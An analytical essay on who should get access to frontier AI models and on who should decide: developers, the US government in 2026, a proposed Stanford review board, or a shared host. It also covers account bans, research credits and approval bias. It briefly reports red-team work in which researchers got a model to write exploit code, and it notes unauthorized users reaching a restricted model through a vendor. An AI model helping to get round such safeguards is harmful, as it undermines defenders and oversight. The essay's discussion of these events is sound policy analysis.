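Providers could also keep old versions running for researchers, as Bucknall and Trager recommended, or they could publish the weights of models they retire. Publishing models as old as GPT-3.5 or the original GPT-4 would probably add little risk. It would reveal trade secrets, but it would let anyone check thousands of existing results.

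### Work that depends on permission

OpenAI's research credits expire after 12 months, and peer reviewers may ask for another experiment after that. The deadline is more of a problem than the amount. Angermeir and colleagues spent roughly $590 on all five of their replications, so a single $1,000 grant would have covered them. The deadline could plausibly delay or prevent some work, but this loss has not been measured.

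Mistaken bans have interrupted at least some research. 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, describes a security researcher known as log4j whose account OpenAI closed on 23 October for "cyber abuse". The researcher had been analyzing the software of a Samsung television at home with OpenAI's services, and lost access to about $500 of credit. Eleven days later OpenAI apologized, restored the account and said the closure was a mistake. An OpenAI researcher who goes by roon said most such blocks are accidents, because the boundary is hard to draw.

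This case is well documented, but log4j was studying a television, not a language model, and got the account back. Few researchers who lose an account can expect as much public attention.

On 8 November, many people complained on social media that OpenAI had closed their accounts, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). Many of the accounts were shared or used to resell access, but some belonged to verified students, and one user claimed to have only read papers with the free version. OpenAI had not commented when the report appeared, so it is unclear how many of the closures were mistakes. A researcher who loses an account also loses its chat history, which may include prompts and notes from an unfinished study.

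People who test a model's safeguards seem especially likely to lose access, but there is little direct evidence of how often this happens or how much work it prevents. Bucknall and Trager drew seven themes from their interviews, none of which concerns bans. Their interviewees described projects limited by access, money or information. This is only mildly reassuring, because the interviews took place in 2023, long before Anthropic was banning millions of accounts every six months.

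A provider's terms can rule out some research without any ban. 机器之心 reported that OpenAI's new usage policies, due to take effect on 20 November, restrict the use of its models and their outputs to train substitute models. This is presumably to stop companies from distilling OpenAI's models, but academics do similar work. Bucknall and Trager cite Alpaca, the Stanford chatbot, as an example of a model trained cheaply on a stronger model's outputs.

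Ordinary research methods can also come close to what a provider's terms prohibit. Dunivin had DeepSeek, an open model, label thousands of passages and used the labels to train small classifiers, which then sorted millions of mentions of models in scientific papers. If the labels had come from an OpenAI model, a cautious university lawyer might have wanted confirmation from OpenAI before approving the project, even though such classifiers hardly compete with ChatGPT.

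Fear of losing access could also lead researchers to avoid a topic or soften criticism of a company that gives them credits. This is the hardest loss to detect, since the researcher may never mention the idea. An anonymous survey could ask researchers what they have avoided and why, and compare those who depend on a company's credits with those who pay for access themselves or use open models. Until someone does this, the claim that bans and terms discourage a lot of research is reasonable but unproven.

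### What free and subsidized access has added

Serving a model through an API also makes some research possible, because few academics could run a very large model themselves, and a study through an API can cost little. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022), Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane estimated that a paper on anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had used at most 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens, with replies of similar length. That would have cost about $24 at OpenAI's prices at the time, and would cost less than $10 at Mythos 5.2 prices.

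New access has also renewed interest in earlier research. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had tried to get language models to give themselves feedback and use it to improve their work. The results with InstructGPT were mediocre, but the researcher started thinking about the project again when ChatGPT became available through the API.

OpenAI planned to give 100,000 academics free access to ChatGPT, starting with 10,000 researchers in the summer of 2026, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Axios reported that each participant would get a year of access roughly equivalent to a ChatGPT Pro account, which costs $200 a month. At that price, the access would be worth $2,400 per person, or $240 million for all 100,000.

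The total of 100,000 includes collaborators invited by successful applicants, so the number of successful applicants may be much smaller. If each invited four collaborators, it would be 20,000. Applicants must also work at selected universities with high research activity, which excludes many of the institutions least able to pay.

To show that scientists find its models useful, OpenAI said that about 1.3 million people a week were using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics. It also described how Barna Saha, Yinzhan Xu and Christopher Ye had used GPT-5.5 Pro to develop a proof about the limits of computer algorithms for high-dimensional geometry, which they then checked and refined themselves. These examples show what researchers can do with good models, but not how much the free accounts add, since all of this happened before the program began and many participants might have paid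 for access anyway.

The program does much less for people who study AI itself. Axios pointed out that it does not meet their central request, access to the weights and training data. Computer scientists can apply, but they receive a better tool for their work and still cannot look inside it. Even large evaluations are awkward to run through a ChatGPT subscription, because they need software that can send thousands of prompts automatically and record exactly which model answered, as an API allows.

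Free access helps a biologist who could not otherwise afford a good model, but not an interpretability researcher who needs activations or a doctor who wants to repeat an experiment on a retired model. The number of free accounts is therefore a poor measure of how much research a company supports.

Subsidies can also come from outside the company that owns the model. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that the US National AI Research Resource, a public program then being planned, should let academics spend its computing credits on calls to models hosted by anyone. It would also run its own interface, where most models would be easy to access and riskier ones would require an application. They estimated that the cost of training one large model at the time, about $9.5 million, would give every AI doctoral student in the United States $500 to spend. That is five times their highest estimate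 of what the bias study could have cost. Researchers could get these public credits without a company's approval, although the company could still refuse to serve them.

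## Who should decide who gets access?

Someone has to decide who may call the model, no matter who pays for the calls. In Mishkin's sketch, the provider judges the applicants. A government, an independent board or an organization that hosts many companies' models could judge them instead, and the US government began doing so in 2026.

### The developer

A developer knows its model better than anyone else because it has run the tests and can see the usage records. It can also tighten its rules on the day it learns of a new danger. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos Preview in April without waiting for a law.

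But the developer also makes money from the people it approves. It has reasons to approve a large customer and refuse a competitor or a critic, and an applicant who suspects this can rarely prove it. Shevlane treats commercial interest and the lack of accountability as obvious objections to structured access. CNBC reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had often included major business customers among those with access to their most powerful models, according to ChinaTechNews' reprint, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). This is weak evidence of favoritism, because large businesses also run many of the systems that most need defending.

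Supporters of open weights propose publishing the model so that nobody has to ask for access. Shevlane replies that this spreads less power than it appears to. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished the freedom to do something from power over what others do. People who download a model gain the freedom to use it as they like, but no say in how anyone else uses it.

Suppose most people in a country object to landlords using a language model to screen tenants' social media posts. If the weights are public, anyone can run the model, including landlords. Parliament could ban the practice, but officials would have to catch landlords one at a time. If the model is available only through an interface, parliament could also order the provider to refuse such requests. "Democratizing" AI can mean letting everyone use it or letting people decide together how it is used, and letting everyone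 use it can make those collective decisions harder to enforce.

Shevlane also doubts that people with little power gain the most when a technology is freely available. Handcuffs mainly help the police, because the law allows them to make arrests. Similarly, an employee can't put the boss under AI surveillance. The comparison with handcuffs works well for surveillance, but less well for a model that explains a legal letter or repairs a program, because such a model can help people who have no authority over anyone.

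Shevlane is right that open release does not give people control over how others use a model. But if a company alone sets the rules for its interface, its users can neither use the model freely nor help decide the rules. Shevlane accepts this and argues that power is shared more widely only if the interface operates under some wider system of government. Laws on underage drinking work this way, since the state decides who may not buy alcohol and shops have to comply. A government could set rules on access to models in the same way, and could require developers to give outside researchers some minimum level of access.

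### The US government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let federal agencies examine their most advanced models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the order was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. By the end of the month, officials had in effect done both. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Quartz (2026).

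| Date | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic turns them off for everyone | |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again | OpenAI opens a preview to about 20 customers |
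| 30 June | The government lifts its export controls | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |
| 9 July | Mythos 5 is still limited to a narrow set of US organizations | OpenAI releases the model to the public after the administration approves |

Anthropic turned the models off for Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Anthropic thought the order met none of these conditions. The letter contained no details of the danger, and officials had described their evidence only verbally.

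The evidence was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to at least eight other models, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the code. The two weeks of talks produced a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

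The government had technical expertise and had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic, the government's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government overreacted to a minor finding despite having good technical staff, but this account comes from Anthropic, which was a party to the dispute.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the government made a request rather than issuing an order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company had told the government which partners were taking part. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. The second account is probably more accurate, since OpenAI waited for the administration's approval before releasing the model to everyone.

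OpenAI complied but objected. It did not want government control over access to become "the long-term default", because this would deny the best tools to developers, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to say this, but restricting a model does hurt defenders, whether a government requires the restriction or a company chooses it.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," Trahan said, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). That is a fair description of the OpenAI preview. Anthropic did receive a legal order, but the order did not specify what the company had to do to make its models available again.

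In both cases the companies won approval by negotiating. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while Amodei stayed out of the talks to reduce friction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Lutnick, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director took part in approving GPT-5.6. A two-person startup is unlikely to get meetings with officials this senior.

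Quartz also reported that Altman was still discussing with the administration whether the government might take a stake in OpenAI. A government's main advantage over a developer is that it does not profit from the applicants it approves. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose some of that advantage and have a reason to be harder on OpenAI's competitors.

### The "trusted partner" list

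Two anonymous sources told CNBC in July that the White House would in future decide which partners could join programs like Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official denied that the government gave approvals and said that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". The denial was hard to believe after the events of June, but CNBC's sources were unnamed and were partly describing plans.

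On 1 August, the administration finished a framework for reviewing new models. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, it previewed the framework to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. It still had not done so by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

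By then the government had a "trusted partner" program that gave members access to the most advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership was possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and described widespread confusion about the list.

There is a reasonable case for hiding the names on such a list, because attackers could use them to choose whom to rob. The case for hiding the criteria is much weaker. Applicants who don't know the criteria can't tell what evidence to send, and they can't cite a rule if officials reject them for a bad reason, such as a political quarrel.

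One part of the framework that became known would exempt lower-cost "open" models from review, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This makes sense if those models are too weak to add much risk. But nobody can recall published weights, so if an exempt model later proves dangerous, the government will have skipped the only review that could have helped.

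The companies still run their own programs. But since October, Anthropic has reviewed applications for the highest tier of its Cyber Verification Program with the government, so officials now take part in at least the riskiest approvals.

### An independent board

In May 2022 four researchers at Stanford proposed that developers share the decision with outsiders. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, were worried that each developer was setting its own policy, so that a single careless one could do great harm and all of them had to discover the same problems separately. They suggested a review board, which would work as follows:

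1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it thinks they most need.
2. A researcher sends a proposal of two or three pages. It explains the aim, the type of access and amount of computing required, and how the researcher will deal with ethical and security risks.
3. At least three members of the board review it, one of them from the developer. They judge its scientific merit, its importance and its plan for avoiding harm, and can put questions to the researcher.
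4. The board's chairs recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the proposal, and the developer decides.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the access.

Liang and colleagues proposed a board with members from universities, industry and civil society. They thought the public would rightly distrust a board full of developers, but that a board without any might lose touch with reality and get little done. They expected norms to emerge from many decisions, each about a particular researcher, model and purpose, much as judges build up case law, rather than from general rules written first.

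The developer makes the final decision, so the board's power comes mostly from publicity, since other people would know if a developer ignored a recommendation. This gives the board some influence over a company that cares about its reputation among researchers, and very little over one that does not. But a developer would have been unlikely to join on stricter terms, since no law required it to join.

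Workload is a more practical problem. OpenAI's academic program had tens of thousands of applicants in 2020. If 20,000 researchers applied to the board in a year and three members read each proposal, the board would have to write 60,000 reviews. If each review took an hour and each member gave 40 hours a year, the board would need 1,500 members. Liang and colleagues wanted to start small, which would help at first, but a small board could not replace the companies' own reviewers.

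The idea does not seem to have caught on. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decide on applications themselves, apart from the cases that Anthropic reviews with the government, and it is unclear whether the Stanford board ever considered a proposal. The plan would not have settled the June disputes, because Liang and colleagues designed it only for research access, not for customer access.

### A shared host

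Shevlane suggests a central repository, a "GitHub for structured access", which would hold models from many developers and let people use them remotely. The repository's experts would decide who could use which abilities of each model and check that users followed the rules. Shevlane mainly had in mind university laboratories and other small developers, which can train a model but can't afford to run an interface, vet applicants and watch for misuse. At present they often have to choose between publishing the weights and letting nobody use the model.

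A shared host would also see more than any one company. If one host had served all the models behind the invented dating profiles, it could have combined the separate records. It could also ban a user from every model at once, so the user could not switch to another provider.

If one host served every developer's models, its mistakes would do more harm. A researcher whom OpenAI suspends by accident can still use Claude, but an accidental suspension by the only host would cut off access to every model. The host would also be an extremely attractive target for thieves, since one break-in could expose many developers' weights. Large companies would probably refuse to hand over their weights for this reason alone, and they also want to keep control of their customers.

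Cloud companies already host models from several developers, but this has not led to a single body deciding who gets access to them all. Anthropic, for example, sets the terms for its cybersecurity program on Amazon Bedrock. A shared host is most plausible for models from universities and small laboratories, because their owners would benefit most from the arrangement and risk the least by joining.

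### Why judges prefer the established

Most early members of these programs were well known. Wingrove and Metz reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing by June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that, after the export order, the government first restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

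Much of this is sensible. Microsoft protects far more people by repairing a flaw in Windows than a small firm does by repairing its own website. A list of members also doesn't show how many large and small organizations applied, so nobody can use it to compare their chances of getting in.

There is a reason to expect bias all the same. Suppose an applicant will misuse the model with probability p, causing harm H, and will otherwise do work worth B. A judge who cares equally about both should approve the application when

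p < B / (B + H)

If the possible harm from misuse is 99 times the benefit of legitimate use, the person judging applications should approve anyone whose chance of misuse is below 1%. But people blame a judge for a disaster much more readily than they thank one for a useful study. A judge who counts only a tenth of the benefit will approve only applicants whose chance of misuse is below about 0.1%. A famous company can perhaps show that it meets this standard, but an honest newcomer usually can't, because the evidence would be a record of earlier work, and some of that work requires access.

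The bias also depends on who is judging. A developer earns revenue when it approves a paying customer, but gains little from a doctoral student who is using free credits and may publish something embarrassing. A government official gets no revenue from either and may be cautious about both. A board of researchers would value the student's work more highly and might therefore underestimate the danger.

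A provider could reduce the problem by giving newcomers a small allowance and weaker, safeguarded features at first, then widening their access as they build a record. For research proposals, it could also hide the applicant's name and institution from the reviewers who judge the science, so that they can't favor Stanford over a small college. Someone else would check the applicant's identity.

#### An agency without access

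The people who decide on access can also overlook organizations that plainly deserve it. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reported in April, citing Axios, that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have Mythos Preview. CISA helps protect the country's critical computer systems, which was also the purpose of Glasswing. The unauthorized users on Discord had been using the model for two weeks.

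It is embarrassing that a Discord group had access while CISA did not, but these were different failures. The group got in through a vendor, and nobody at Anthropic chose it. CISA's absence was a failure of selection, though it is unclear whether the agency had asked for access. Anthropic had not shut out the whole government, since the National Security Agency was already using Mythos.

Tech Brew noted that Anthropic had not published a full list of Glasswing's members, so outsiders learned about CISA only because a journalist found out. A provider worried about attackers could publish how many hospitals, banks, government agencies and other kinds of organization it has admitted. That would reveal most gaps without naming anyone.

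#### Nationality and country

The order of 12 June excluded people based on nationality, not location. Under its terms, a Canadian at a laboratory in Boston lost access, as did Anthropic's foreign employees, while an American in Toronto did not. This rule is difficult for a university to follow because members of a research group often share an account, and an API key does not show who is using it. Many identity checks would not help either, because a driver's license does not usually prove citizenship.

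The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of their AI users. Universities that followed this advice might have to bar some doctoral students from tools their classmates use.

When the government relaxed the rules, it restored access to US organizations first. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of its partners in the US and abroad. A foreign hospital that runs the same software as an American one has the same flaws to repair, and attackers can reach it just as easily. The risk that a hostile government might get the model is a reason to exclude particular countries, but not every country outside the US.

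The companies also restrict access by location. OpenAI's research credits are available only in countries where it offers its API, and Anthropic bans use from certain places. These rules are at least public, so a researcher can check them before applying.

#### Refusals and appeals

A refused applicant needs to know which requirement they failed to meet. Providers have some reason to hide how their checks work, since a fraudster who learns that a forged letter gave them away will forge a better one. But a provider can still tell an honest applicant that it could not confirm their employer, or that their project was too risky for the tier they chose. OpenAI's secrecy about its Daybreak checks protects the checks but may leave honest applicants unsure why they were refused.

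The Stanford proposal handles this better than a form does, because reviewers can raise a doubt while the researcher can still answer it or ask for less access. That conversation might prevent many refusals.

Where it does not help, the applicant needs someone outside the company to review the decision. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's terms provide for this. Anthropic had no better option in June, though it could send a co-founder to see the commerce secretary.

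An independent board may be more useful for appeals than for first decisions, because it would have far fewer cases. If a provider refused half of 20,000 applicants and a tenth of the refused applicants appealed, the board would hear 1,000 cases. If each case needed three one-hour reviews and each member worked 40 hours, the board would need 75 members, compared with 1,500 to review every application. Members could see confidential evidence that the applicant could not, as long as they had no stake in the provider and could overrule it.
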